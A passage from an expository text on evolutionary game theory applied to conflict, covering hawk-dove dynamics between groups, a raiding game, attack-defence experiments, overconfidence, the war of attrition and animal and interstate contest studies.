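Earlier experiments found much weaker effects. In 1995, Van Huyck and colleagues ran at most 70 rounds of simultaneous choices and found only weak evidence of convergence with two populations and none with one. Friedman's 1996 experiments used 10 to 16 rounds at a time. With two populations, play came within one player of full separation in only 14% of cases and stayed within two players of the mixed equilibrium in 81%. Oprea and colleagues attribute the difference to time, since continuous play allows far more adjustment than a few dozen rounds.

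### When people see only a few opponents

The screen in Santa Cruz, which showed each player how the whole other side was behaving, may have mattered as much as the time. A gang member knows only about a few recent encounters. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) show in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that when people judge from small samples, both sides can keep a mixture of hawks and doves instead of separating, so the fighting continues.

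Suppose V is nine tenths of C, so that hawk is the better choice against any side with fewer than 90% hawks. Half the people on each side base their choice on one past opponent, and the other half on nine. Side 1 is all hawk except for 1% who play dove, and side 2 has been playing dove. Someone on side 2 who has seen eight hawks and one dove will play hawk, because eight ninths is slightly less than 90%. Nearly 5% of newcomers on side 2 will see at least one dove and play hawk. On side 1, newcomers who have seen only one opponent will play dove if that opponent was a hawk, which makes about 2.4% of newcomers there doves. That is more than double the original 1%, so the unequal peace breaks down.

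The result holds only when some people rely on very small samples and others on larger ones, and V/C is not too close to one half. If everyone looks at the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, the sides still separate from almost any starting point. *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi and Heller, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people who compare the payoffs from a few past encounters. So fixed opponents can keep fighting even when C exceeds V, because they know too little about each other.

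### Conventions about who yields

In the equations, a small difference in the starting shares of hawks decides which side ends up playing hawk. Real people may instead coordinate on something they can see, even if it is unrelated to strength or the value of the prize.

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, ran a hawk-dove experiment with 640 people, mostly students in Sydney. In most sessions, a computer randomly labelled half the players red and half blue, and players could see each opponent's colour. Over 32 rounds with changing opponents, a convention developed in which one colour tended to play hawk and the other dove. The theory predicts such a convention only between players of different colours. Two players of the same colour have no label to tell them apart, so they should keep playing hawk at the rate predicted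 for a single population.

The players also tried a version with a third, cooperative strategy. Both got 3 points if both used it, but a player who used it could be exploited by the other. People whose colour had been disadvantaged by the convention mostly cooperated with each other, while people whose colour had been favoured did not.

Similarly, marked chickens in one experiment received more pecks than unmarked ones. *Discriminating by Tagging* bases its model on this experiment. If birds recognise the other type but not their own, the model has two stable outcomes, and in each, one type suffers more attacks whether it is a minority or a majority.

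Precedent is another possible basis for a convention. Each period in Santa Cruz began with random strategies, which sometimes left one half of the players with more than two thirds hawks and the other half with fewer. When this split matched the previous period's roles, those roles returned about 90% of the time. When it reversed them, the old roles and the new ones were about equally likely to emerge. When the random start did not clearly favour either arrangement, the old roles usually returned. A side that has yielded before is therefore likely to yield again, but a large enough disturbance can change this.

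The standard example among animals is ownership, where an animal fights for a territory it already holds and yields when it is the intruder. If each contestant is the owner half the time, two animals that follow this rule average V/2 each, or 6 when V = 12 and C = 18. Against an animal that follows the rule, one that always fights averages 4.5 and one that never fights averages 3, so neither can spread. The opposite rule, where the intruder always wins, is also stable in the model but seems less plausible, since territories would constantly change hands.

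Settling disputes by ownership is fairer than settling them by colour, because the same animal is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder, while a player's colour stays the same. The ownership rule keeps the peace only if both sides agree on who the owner is. If two gangs each regard a street corner as theirs, both will fight for it even though they are following the rule.

### Size and strength

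If every encounter involves one person from each side, members of the smaller side have more encounters each. When a gang of 100 faces a gang of 400, members of the smaller gang average four times as many encounters as members of the larger one. If people adjust after each encounter, the smaller gang adapts faster, which would help it become the hawks after a peaceful start but make it more likely to yield after a violent one.

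Group size matters in another way when people also meet members of their own group. In *Altruism in groups*, Brunetti, El-Azouzi and Altman (2014) model two groups whose members meet at random, with each group using the strategy that is best for its members as a whole. Members of a small group rarely meet each other, so nearly all the harm from their aggression falls on outsiders. In an example where V is two thirds of C, the smaller group plays hawk and the larger plays dove if the smaller group makes up less than a quarter of the population. They report that both groups play a mix of hawk and dove once the smaller one exceeds 37%, although their equations put this point at one third. Groups of equal size play hawk about 22% of the time, while individuals acting for themselves do so two thirds of the time. The model assumes that members act for their group, which real fighters may not do.

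Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq (2023), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, examined what happens when one side is stronger, meaning that it earns more from any given combination of choices. They recruited 216 people in Bologna and put them in groups of four red players and four blue players. Each group played 15 rounds, with players choosing from an eleven-point scale between hawk and dove. The players then formed new groups and started again, five times in all.

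| Points when | Strong side gets | Weak side gets |
|---|---|---|
| both play hawk | 6 | 4 |
| the weak side yields | 87 | 13 |
| the strong side yields | 35 | 65 |

The strong side was more dovish than the weak side in 97.8% of cases. It had more to lose from a fight, since yielding to a hawk earned it 35 points and fighting back only 6. The weak side earned 13 points for yielding and 4 for fighting back, so it had less reason to yield. By the end, players reached one of the stable outcomes, in which one side yields, in 45.4% of encounters, compared with 19.6% when the sides were equal. Efficiency was also higher (73% against 58%), and earnings were slightly less unequal.

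The strong side in this experiment was richer but no better at fighting, and a higher chance of winning would change the payoffs differently. In the sessions with equal sides, the two sides barely separated, differing by only 1.2 points on the ten-point range. Players in those sessions saw only their own opponent's choice after each round, so the result fits the prediction that limited information keeps both sides mixed. But they also had only 15 rounds at a time and eleven choices instead of two, and either could have slowed the separation.

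### Two sides or one pool

Most real groups fall between the two settings. A gang may have one main enemy but also clash with others, and its members may fight among themselves. *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games* (Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2016) represents this with a number κ, the weight of encounters with the other side, and 1 − κ, the weight of encounters within one's own side. A member of side 1 then faces an average hawk share of (1 − κ)h₁ + κh₂.

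When κ is below one half, hawks on a member's own side discourage fighting more than hawks on the other side do, and both sides settle at a hawk share of V/C, as in a single population. For one side to become all hawk and the other all dove, κ may need to be well above one half. In that state, a member of the dove side meets hawks in a share κ of encounters, so yielding is the better choice only if κ exceeds V/C. A member of the hawk side meets hawks in a share 1 − κ, so fighting is the better choice only if 1 − κ is below V/C. With V = 12 and C = 18, both conditions hold only if κ exceeds two thirds. If κ is between one half and two thirds, one side is all hawk and the other remains mixed.

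The threshold rises with the stakes when V is more than half of C. If V is 90% of C, two groups that have 80% of their encounters with each other will not fully separate. When full separation occurs with κ below 1, members of the hawkish side still fight each other, because the model gives each person one strategy for all encounters.

Benndorf and colleagues tested six values of κ on 144 students, in six sessions with two sides of 12. When κ was 0.4 or less, the two sides' hawk shares never differed by more than 13 percentage points in the last minute. With κ = 1 they differed by 93 points on average, a much cleaner separation than in Santa Cruz, where the periods were shorter. At κ = 0.6, three sessions showed a clear split and three looked more like a single population.

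Behavior was again less settled on the yielding side. With κ = 1, at least 96% of the hawkish side played hawk in every session, but so did up to almost 20% of the other side. At κ = 0.8, the two sides switched roles several times in some sessions. Benndorf and colleagues interpret this as resistance by people who could see that their side was heading for the lower payoff. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, offer another explanation, that random errors in people's choices make separation less extreme.

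Two armies facing each other across a front are close to κ = 1. A city where each gang has five or six rivals is closer to a single pool, in which the groups are the contestants and no gang is always the one that yields. But even in a city with many gangs, a gang that can recognise its rivals may play hawk against one and dove against another, so each rivalry can settle separately.

The outcome also depends on whom people copy. The equations assume that members of the yielding side compare themselves only with each other. If they instead compare themselves with the hawks on the other side, who take the whole prize, they may conclude that fighting pays, although they would be beaten if they tried the same tactics. Two gangs that recruit from the same streets and admire the same fighters could therefore behave like a single population in which fighting persists, even if they fight only each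 other.

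## Attackers and defenders with different aims

In the hawk-dove game, the same two opponents stop fighting each other once one is always willing to fight and the other always yields. Both want the same prize, and the side that yields loses only its share of it. In other conflicts, the two sides have different aims from the start. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, contrast two ant colonies that want the same food with raiders who want to take livestock that their neighbours want to keep.

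Conflicts of this second kind are common. *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) reports that in more than two thirds of some 2,000 militarised disputes between states since 1816, one state wanted change and the other did not. In a simple model of such conflicts, violence between the same two sides can continue indefinitely without declining.

### A raiding game

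Suppose in each period the attacker either attacks or holds, and the defender either guards or relaxes. An attack on a relaxed defender transfers a payoff of B from the defender to the attacker. Guarding always repels an attack but reduces the defender's payoff by g, which is less than B. A repelled attack reduces the attacker's payoff by K. The table gives the attacker's payoff first.

| | Defender guards | Defender relaxes |
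|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks | −K, −g | B, −B |
| Attacker holds | 0, −g | 0, 0 |

In every cell of the payoff table, one side would do better by switching. If nobody raids, guards are a waste of money, so defenders stop guarding. This attracts raids, which make guarding worthwhile again, and the guards then make raiding unprofitable. The two sides therefore cannot each settle on one strategy, although they can in hawk-dove.

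The only equilibrium is mixed. Let p be the probability of an attack and q the probability that the defender guards. A defender who relaxes loses pB on average and one who guards loses g, so defenders are indifferent when p = g/B. An attack earns (1 − q)B − qK on average and holding earns nothing, so attackers are indifferent when q = B/(B + K).

With B = 10, K = 5 and g = 2, attackers raid in 20% of periods and defenders guard in two thirds of periods, so on average two raids in three fail. The loot from each successful raid equals the losses from two failed ones, so attackers average zero, the same as if they stayed at home. Defenders lose an average of 2 per period to raids and the cost of guarding.

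### Making raids more dangerous

The attackers' losses, K, do not appear in the formula for how often they attack. If K doubles from 5 to 10, the long-run attack rate stays at 20%, and guarding falls from two thirds to one half.

| | Attack rate | Guarding rate | Raids that succeed | Attackers' average casualty loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10, K = 5, g = 2 | 20% | 67% | 33% | 0.67 |
| K rises to 10 | 20% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
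| B rises to 20 | 10% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| g falls to 1 | 10% | 67% | 33% | 0.33 |

This happens because each side's behaviour has to keep the other side indifferent. When failed raids do attackers more harm, attackers need better odds to keep raiding. They get those odds because defenders guard less once raids become rarer. Defenders keep cutting back until raids are again frequent enough to make guarding worthwhile, and that frequency depends only on g and B. Richer targets suffer fewer raids for a similar reason, since their owners guard them more.

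The result depends on defenders being free to change how often they guard. If a garrison has standing orders to guard two thirds of the time, raising K above 5 makes raids a loss on average, and they stop. The result also assumes that defenders gain nothing from killing raiders. If they value each unit of harm to the attackers as much as a unit of their own property, the attack rate becomes g/(B + K), and doubling K lowers it from 13% to 10%.

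The same reasoning casts doubt on two remedies that De Dreu and Gross suggest for outsiders who want to reduce attacks. The first is to penalise the spoils of victory. If sanctions halve what raiders gain from a success but victims still lose 10, guarding drops to 50% and the attack rate stays at 20%. The second is aid that makes the status quo more comfortable for would-be attackers. If they receive 3 in every period in which they hold, guarding falls to 47% and the attack rate is again unchanged. Either policy ends the raids only if it makes raiding a relaxed target unattractive. De Dreu and Gross cite experiments in which people exploit others less when they expect punishment. The game also predicts this reduction, but it lasts only until defenders respond by guarding less.

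### Waves of raids and vigilance

Now let each side be a large population whose members copy whoever on their own side is doing better. With p as the share of attackers who raid and q as the share of defenders who guard, the two-population replicator equations are:

- dp/dt = p(1 − p)[B − (B + K)q]
- dq/dt = q(1 − q)[Bp − g]

With the original numbers, raiding spreads when fewer than two thirds of defenders guard, and guarding spreads when more than a fifth of attackers raid. The table shows a population that starts with too few guards to stop raiding from spreading.

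| | Attackers who raid | Defenders who guard | Encounters with a successful raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding at its lowest | 20% | 40% | 12% |
| Raiding at its peak | 52% | 67% | 17% |
| Guarding at its peak | 20% | 87% | 3% |
| Raiding at its lowest | 3% | 67% | 1% |

After the last row, guarding falls back to 40% and the cycle repeats. A formula in Hofbauer's *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (1996) implies that p²(1 − p)⁸q¹⁰(1 − q)⁵ stays constant along the path, so every wave is the same size. Hofbauer compares such cycles to those of predators and prey.

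Over a full cycle, the average rates of raiding and guarding equal their equilibrium values. The share of raiders ends each cycle where it began, so the advantage of raiding over holding must average zero. This requires guarding to average two thirds. By the same argument, raiding averages 20%.

Heavier casualties can therefore appear to reduce raiding even though they leave its average frequency unchanged. Suppose the population is at equilibrium when new weapons or fortifications double K from 5 to 10. Raiding first drops from 20% to about 6%. Guarding then declines to 33% and raiding climbs to 43%, so that raiding still averages 20% over the whole cycle.

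Small changes in how people adapt make the waves shrink or grow instead of repeating forever at the same size. They shrink if people switch, a few at a time, to whichever action currently has the highest payoff, instead of copying successful neighbours. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, report that games of this kind settle at the mixed equilibrium under this rule. The waves also shrink if a small, steady number of people try the other action at random. Hofbauer describes a variant proposed by Maynard Smith, which divides each side's rate of change by its average payoff plus a constant. This variant leads to the mixed equilibrium in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but raiding fits that condition only roughly.

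Slow information, by contrast, makes each wave of raiding larger than the last. Defenders who set this month's guard by last month's raids keep adding guards after raiding has started to fall and keep removing them after it has started to rise.

Small populations can also widen the cycle. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, studied matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When each person compares payoffs with one randomly chosen member of their own side, the cycle spirals outward in any finite population. *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics* (2008) reports the same for a second imitation rule. If successful individuals instead leave more offspring, and each newcomer replaces someone at random, the cycle spirals inward once the population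 exceeds a critical size.

In a gang of thirty, an outward spiral could end with the last raider giving up. The raids then stop because there are no raiders left to copy. But the defenders gradually relax, so the first person to try a raid years later will probably succeed and attract imitators.

### Attack and defence in the laboratory

De Dreu and Gross build their account on the same asymmetry. Attackers do best when they mismatch the defender, attacking when defenses are weak and holding back when they are strong, while defenders do best when they match the attacker. Defenders should therefore display their strength, and attackers should hide their intentions.

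In one experimental contest, an attacker and a defender receive equal sums and secretly decide how much to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more, the attacker takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise both keep what they have not spent. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) puts the attacker's predicted chance of success at about 30%. In theory, neither player should spend more than about 63% of their money, but many do. The fighting destroys roughly 40% of the two players' combined wealth.

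In one experiment, 35 attacker-defender pairs played 40 rounds each. Attackers tended to spend more when the defender had spent little over the previous three rounds, and the attackers who followed this pattern most closely earned the most. Defenders spent more when recent attacks had been heavy. These two responses drive the cycle in the raiding game. Average spending fell on both sides over the 40 rounds and showed no waves, but the average could hide waves within individual pairs, since the pairs were unlikely to rise and fall at the same time.

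De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016) extended the contest to groups in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*. They recruited 276 people for 46 contests, each between three attackers and three defenders. Everyone received 20 units per round and chose how many to put into their group's fighting fund. If the attackers' fund was larger, the attackers divided the defenders' remaining units among themselves. Each contest had five ordinary rounds and five under a changed rule.

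In the ordinary rounds, attackers won 22.5% of the time, below the equilibrium prediction of 32.45%. They contributed less than predicted, and defenders contributed more. De Dreu and colleagues then examined whether attackers lacked motivation or coordination.

| Changed rule | Attackers who contributed nothing | Attackers' success |
|---|---|---|
| Members could pay to punish others in their group | fell from 23% to 13% | no significant change (about 24% overall) |
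| Members chose one after another, in view of their group | fell from 31% to 23% | rose from 20% to 35% |

Punishment reduced free riding among attackers, but most of the extra money they contributed was wasted. Letting them choose in sequence almost doubled their success without significantly changing how much they contributed. An attack fails unless the attackers outspend the defenders in total, so one attacker who spends 15 while two partners spend nothing will lose to three defenders who spend 6 each. In sequence, later members can see earlier contributions and either add to a large one or save their money after a small one. Defenders gained little from punishment or sequential choice, since most of them were already contributing.

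The experiment supports the idea that coordination is the attackers' main difficulty, at least for small groups with a few rounds to learn. It leaves out the lasting effects of defeat, because every player started each round with 20 units, whereas a real war party that lost half its members would be weaker the next time.

De Dreu and colleagues compare these results with records from outside the laboratory. Hostile takeovers of companies succeeded in 40% of 1,637 cases, and predators hunting in groups succeeded about a third of the time against prey that fought back. For disputes between states, De Dreu and Gross give a success rate of 25%. This figure depends heavily on what counts as failure. Of 1,296 disputes with a known outcome, 985 ended in stalemate and 76 in compromise. Attackers won outright in 163 and defenders in only 72. Attackers seem unsuccessful mainly because a stalemate preserves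 the status quo and so counts as a failure for them.

In the raiding game, the share of raids that succeed is K/(B + K), so a low success rate suggests that attackers lose little by failing compared with what they gain by succeeding. At a success rate of one third, a failed attack loses half as much as a successful one gains. The game does not explain why that ratio should be similar for wolves, companies and states, and the similarity may be a coincidence.

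### Numbers and surprise

ProSocial World's *The Ends of War* (2016), an essay on a workshop about evolution and war, states that deadly conflict between groups of chimpanzees or hunter-gatherers tends to occur only when the attackers outnumber their targets and can surprise them. If this is right, attackers often know whether a target is vulnerable before they attack, whereas in the raiding game they have to guess.

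If raiders scout first and turn back when they find guards, K covers only the wasted journey, say 0.5. Raiders still set out in 20% of periods, but defenders now guard about 95% of the time, so only one expedition in 21 finds an unguarded target. An observer would record a success rate of 100% by counting attacks, but less than 5% by counting expeditions. De Dreu and Triki write that group defence is strong enough to prevent defeat in most conflicts, which is compatible with one-sided killings if attackers usually turn back.

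Constant vigilance describes chimpanzees poorly, however, because they split into small parties to find food and a lone animal cannot guard itself. Guarding would mean staying together and eating less, which may not be worthwhile if raiders are seldom near. With B = 10 and g = 2, guarding is worthwhile only if defenders face a raid in at least 20% of periods. If raiders can reach them in only 10%, they never guard and every raid succeeds, so there is no cycle. The number of raids then depends on how often attackers find an isolated victim, and lowering g has no effect until it falls below 1.

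Superior numbers matter less when the defender can prepare for them. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues calculate that in the two-player contest, an attacker's chance of success rises steeply until the attacker has about two thirds of the defender's resources, then levels off even if the attacker has far more. A larger attacker has little reason to commit more resources, because it can win only what the defender has left. In a chimpanzee raid, by contrast, the advantage comes from several males catching one neighbour alone, while the rest of the victim's community, which may be as large as theirs, is too far away to help.

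It can also be hard to say which side is the attacker. De Dreu and Triki describe chimpanzee border patrols as the defence of a territory against intruders, but a patrol that crosses the border and kills a neighbour has carried out a raid. Human attackers have reasons to pose as defenders. De Dreu and Gross recall that in 1939 the SS faked a Polish attack at Gleiwitz, which let Hitler present the invasion of Poland the next morning as self-defence.

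## Unequal strength, misjudgement and how long fights last

In the basic game, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of winning. Now suppose that one side wins an escalated fight with probability w, its fighting strength, and the other side wins with probability 1 − w. Against a hawk, the first side then averages wV − (1 − w)C by fighting and still gets nothing by yielding. Fighting a hawk therefore pays only if

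w > C/(V + C).

With V = 12 and C = 18, the threshold is 0.6, so even a side that wins 55% of its fights does better by yielding to a hawk.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's average from a fight | Weaker side's average from a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal sides) | −3 | −3 |
| 55% | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 60% | 0 | −6 |
| 70% | 3 | −9 |
| 90% | 9 | −15 |

If the stronger side wins 70% of fights, its members do better as hawks whatever the other side does. They average 3 instead of 0 against a hawk, and get 12 instead of 6 against a dove. Hawks therefore take over the stronger side from any mixed starting point. Once hawks make up more than 40% of the stronger side, members of the weaker side do better as doves. Eventually the weaker side always yields, and the violence stops.

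When the stronger side has a 55% chance of winning a fight, neither side gains by fighting a hawk, so either could end up yielding. The stronger side still has an advantage, because the weaker side starts to give way once 57% of the stronger side are hawks, while the stronger side gives way only if more than 80% of the weaker side are. If both sides start with the same share of hawks, the stronger side takes the prize. But if 90% of the weaker side and only half of the stronger side start as hawks, the weaker side takes it.

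A more valuable prize lowers the threshold. With V = 12 and C = 6 it is one third, so both sides keep fighting unless one of them has less than a one-in-three chance of winning. The two sides can also value the prize differently. If C is 18, a side with a 30% chance of winning should still fight a hawk if the prize is worth more than 42 to it. *Assessment during Intergroup Contests* (Green, Briffa and Cant, 2021) describes a possible case in meerkats. Larger groups usually win, but groups with pups can beat larger ones, perhaps because they need new territory to feed their young.

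### When both sides expect to win

The two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 0.6, but each side can believe that its own chance does. Suppose each side wins half its fights but thinks it will win 65%. Each expects to gain 1.5 per fight, so both play hawk and fighting returns, with each side losing 3 per fight on average.

This takes the smallest errors when the sides are evenly matched. Each must then overestimate its chances by more than 10 percentage points, while a side with a true chance of 30% must overestimate by more than 30. Higher costs require larger errors. If C doubles to 36, the threshold rises to 0.75, and evenly matched sides must each overestimate by more than 25 points.

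The errors needed to cause a fight are larger still if the sides can negotiate. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) explains that war is puzzling because states could avoid the costs of fighting through a bargain that reflects their relative power. With a 70% chance of winning, the stronger side expects 3 from a fight and the weaker side −9, so both would prefer to split the prize 8.4 to 3.6. Two sides that each believe they have a 65% chance would also prefer an even split, which gives them 6 each instead of an expected 1.5. Equally confident sides would find no acceptable division only if each put its chance above 80%.

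Experience should correct such beliefs. Suppose a side holds its 65% estimate as firmly as if it had won 13 of 20 earlier fights. If it wins five of the next ten, its estimate drops to the 60% threshold. If it holds the estimate as firmly as if it had won 65 of 100, the same correction takes 50 more fights, with half of them won. Overconfidence is therefore a better explanation of why fights start than of why they continue, unless something keeps the false beliefs in place.

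### Could evolution favour overconfidence?

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler proposed in 2011 that natural selection could do this. In their model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. A lone claimant takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight and the stronger one wins. Each misjudges the other's strength to some extent, so a stronger rival sometimes wrongly stays away and a weak claimant gets the resource.

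A simple example shows why this can reward boldness. Suppose a rival looks as strong as the claimant, so the claimant is actually stronger half the time. Rivals also make mistakes, contesting the claim three times in four when they are stronger and once in four when they are weaker. A stronger claimant always gets V, while a weaker one gets V a quarter of the time and suffers C otherwise. The average payoff from claiming is 5V/8 − 3C/8, which is positive if V exceeds 0.6C.

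With V = 12 and C = 18, that average is 0.75. Individuals who slightly overestimate their strength will make such claims, while those who claim only when they look stronger will miss this gain. In Johnson and Fowler's version, however, each fighter incurs C, including the winner. The claim then gains on average only if V exceeds 0.8C, and with the same values it loses 1.5 on average.

The advantage also shrinks as overconfidence spreads, because fewer rivals stay away by mistake. In the example, the average falls to −3 against a rival who always claims, if only the loser is harmed.

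Johnson and Fowler concluded that populations become overconfident when the resource is valuable enough compared with the cost of competing, and that unbiased judgement is stable only under limited conditions. But their model can also produce underconfidence, as *Overconfidence is universal?* points out. Johnson and Fowler's explanation of human overconfidence depends on the speculation that benefits were high relative to costs for much of human history. *Overconfidence is universal?* compared four populations and found that overconfidence varied with the type of task, how much people knew about it and what they stood to gain.

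Another objection is that people can act boldly without holding a false belief. In the example, someone who knew that their chance of being stronger was exactly 50% would make the same claim, because the rival might stay away. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, argue that a cognitive bias can be optimal while an outcome bias is not, and that theories about the benefits of overestimating one's chances in conflict do not account for this difference.

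Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the point with a bet that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs $1. People who accept it will nearly always lose, but they are right to accept, and they can do so without misjudging the odds. In their model, even a small difference between the costs of two errors strongly affects choices, whether or not beliefs are accurate. Their experiment also supported an effect of unequal costs, but a prompt meant to trigger a bias towards seeing intentional agents behind events had no detectable effect on choices. The experiment did not involve fighting, so it shows only that behaviour alone is weak evidence of a biased belief.

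*The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) argues that biased beliefs could evolve because brains often cannot keep track of all the relevant probabilities and harms. A built-in bias may be faster and take less effort than calculating each time, and it may evolve more easily from what is already there. The paper compares such a bias to a smoke alarm, which goes off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. However, a bias towards caution could evolve in the same way if defeat was the more harmful mistake.

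What might reduce violence depends on which explanation is correct. If a gang attacks because it wrongly believes it wins most fights, evidence that it wins only half of them could discourage it. If it attacks because its rivals often back down, it may already know its record, in which case the same evidence would not discourage it.

### How long to hold out

In hawk-dove, a fight is a single event with a fixed loss. In a siege or a long exchange of threats, losses mount until one side gives up. Maynard Smith modelled this in 1974 as the war of attrition, in which each side chooses how long to persist. Both lose one unit of payoff per unit of time until one quits, and the other then takes V.

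No fixed persistence time is stable. If everyone holds out for exactly 5 units of time, someone who holds out slightly longer wins every contest. In a single population, the stable strategy is to quit at a random time, with the times distributed so that the opponent gains nothing by staying longer or leaving sooner.

Suppose a side considers staying for a short extra time dt. This costs dt and wins V if the opponent quits in the meantime. If opponents quit at rate r, the expected gain is rV dt. Staying and quitting are equally good only if rV = 1, so each side must quit at the constant rate 1/V. The probability that a side is willing to hold out beyond time x is then exp(−x/V), and the density of persistence times is

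(1/V)exp(−x/V).

On average, a side is willing to persist for V units of time. The contest ends as soon as either side quits, which happens at rate 2/V, so it lasts V/2 on average. Each side therefore loses V/2 on average by fighting and has an even chance of winning V, so its average net gain is zero.

With V = 12, the average contest lasts 6 units of time, and the two sides' combined losses average 12. About 13.5% of contests last longer than 12 units, and in these even the winner's losses exceed the value of the prize. A side with losses of 20 has no more reason to quit than it had at the start, because it cannot recover those losses and the opponent is as likely to give up in the next moment as ever. The fight will last another 6 units on average. Long, ruinous fights over small prizes can therefore happen even if neither side has misjudged anything.

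If daily losses from fighting double, both sides quit twice as fast. Contests last half as long and total losses stay the same, whereas in hawk-dove a higher C reduces total losses once C exceeds V.

Two fixed opponents can avoid a fight, as in hawk-dove. If one side always holds out for longer than V units, the other does best by quitting at once. The first side then takes the prize, and neither gains by changing strategy. The random war of attrition better describes opponents who cannot tell which of them should yield.

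### How the loser decides to stop

In the simple war of attrition, strength does not affect who quits first. Biologists who study real contests distinguish two ways in which it could matter. Under self-assessment, a side gives up when its own losses reach a limit, and stronger sides have higher limits. Under mutual assessment, a side gives up when it realises that its opponent is stronger. Mutual assessment saves the weaker side from a pointless fight, but it requires information about the opponent.

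Under self-assessment, a side that can bear losses of 10 gives up when its losses reach 10, whether its stronger opponent could have borne 20 or 200. The loser's strength therefore determines how long a contest lasts. The winner's strength has a weaker positive association with length, because only strong sides can outlast opponents that hold out for a long time. Under mutual assessment, a stronger winner shortens the contest because the loser recognises the difference sooner.

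| | When the loser is stronger | When the winner is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | contests last longer | contests last slightly longer |
| Mutual assessment | contests last longer | contests end sooner |

The two rules also predict different fight lengths when the opponents are equally strong. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* notes that two strong opponents should fight longer than two weak ones under self-assessment, but that both pairs should fight for about the same time under mutual assessment.

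Injuries complicate the test because a strong opponent can inflict damage faster and so push the loser to its limit sooner, even if the loser attends only to its own wounds. Finding that fights are shorter when the winner is stronger is therefore compatible with both rules, although finding that they are longer would count against mutual assessment.

Green woodhoopoes, whose groups compete by calling, may be an example of self-assessment. Residents win the short contests, but the group with more members wins those lasting more than 15 minutes. Green and colleagues suggest that smaller groups may give up because they can no longer keep calling, without having compared themselves with their rivals.

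### Mongooses that do not count their rivals

Rayner and colleagues tested the two rules on banded mongoose groups in Uganda, using physical escalation as a proxy for cost. They measured a group's strength by its number of males over six months old and by the age of its oldest male. Their main analysis covered 253 contests between 35 different pairs of groups.

| Number of males in | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval | Change in the odds of physical fighting |
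|---|---|---|---|
| the losing group | 0.52 | 0.16 to 0.94 | +68% |
| the winning group | 0.24 | −0.12 to 0.63 | +27% |

Each coefficient is the change in the log odds for an increase of one standard deviation in the number of males. If 45% of contests would otherwise become physical, such an increase in the losing group raises this to about 58%. The age of the oldest male had no clear effect in either group (coefficient 0.11 for both). When the researchers kept only the 229 contests they had classified with high confidence, the coefficients for the number of males were 0.57 for losers and 0.33 for winners.

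Mutual assessment predicts a negative coefficient for the winning group, but the data are compatible with only a small one. The evidence that the losers' numbers matter more than the winners' is weaker, since the two confidence intervals overlap widely. A simpler possible explanation for both positive coefficients is that having more males present makes a physical fight between at least two of them more likely.

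A group would have benefited from knowing its rival's numbers. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* drew on records of 598 contests over 19 years, of which 90 had a clear winner and full data on the sex, age and weight of the groups' members. It compared models that predicted the winner from differences in group size, weight and age. The best predictors were the differences in the number of males and in the age of the oldest male, and the number of males had the stronger effect. The group with the older of the two oldest males won 66 of the 90 contests, or 73%, although this figure does not separate the effect of his age from that of numbers.

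The researchers think old males help because they have more experience of fighting. Only 13 of 66 oldest males were the heaviest in their group, so size is an unlikely explanation. The number of contests a male had fought in roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in age. But any male who lives longer will have seen more fights, so this does not separate experience from other effects of age.

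The advantage also fades as the senior male ages. Among groups that had the older senior male, his average age was 8.3 years in those that won and 10.0 years in those that lost. Each standard deviation increase in his age reduced the odds of victory by about 70%, and males over 11 appeared to be a liability.

So relative numbers help determine who wins, but mongooses do not seem to use them when deciding whether to fight. Rayner and colleagues suggest that judging a rival group in the short time before a contest is not worthwhile, whereas a group can learn about its own strength over a long period, for instance through play-fighting. If they are right, violence should increase when all groups grow, because each becomes more willing to fight. Under mutual assessment, equal growth on both sides would largely cancel out.

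### Wars between states

Many theories of war assume something like mutual assessment, in which fighting shows each side how strong the other is and the war ends once they agree on how strong each is. Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, tested this on 44 wars between 1823 and 2003, each between two states and with a clear winner. His main measure of strength combined population, armed forces, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production.

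Wars lasted longer when the loser was stronger (p = 0.02) and also when the winner was stronger (p = 0.015). The sizes of the two armies showed the same pattern. This counts against mutual assessment, under which stronger winners should have ended wars sooner. It does not fully fit self-assessment either, under which the winner's strength should matter less than the loser's. Briffa suggests that winners may keep fighting after they could have stopped, to punish the loser or get better terms.

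A less strategic explanation is that large states have more territory to conquer and more reserves to call up, so wars between them could take longer whatever their leaders know. Briffa also ran 15 tests of war length on 44 wars, using five measures of strength, and two of those measures showed no clear effect for winners or losers. He left out wars without a clear outcome, which excluded stalemates, where neither side had reason to think it was the weaker one.

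### Why groups are harder to judge

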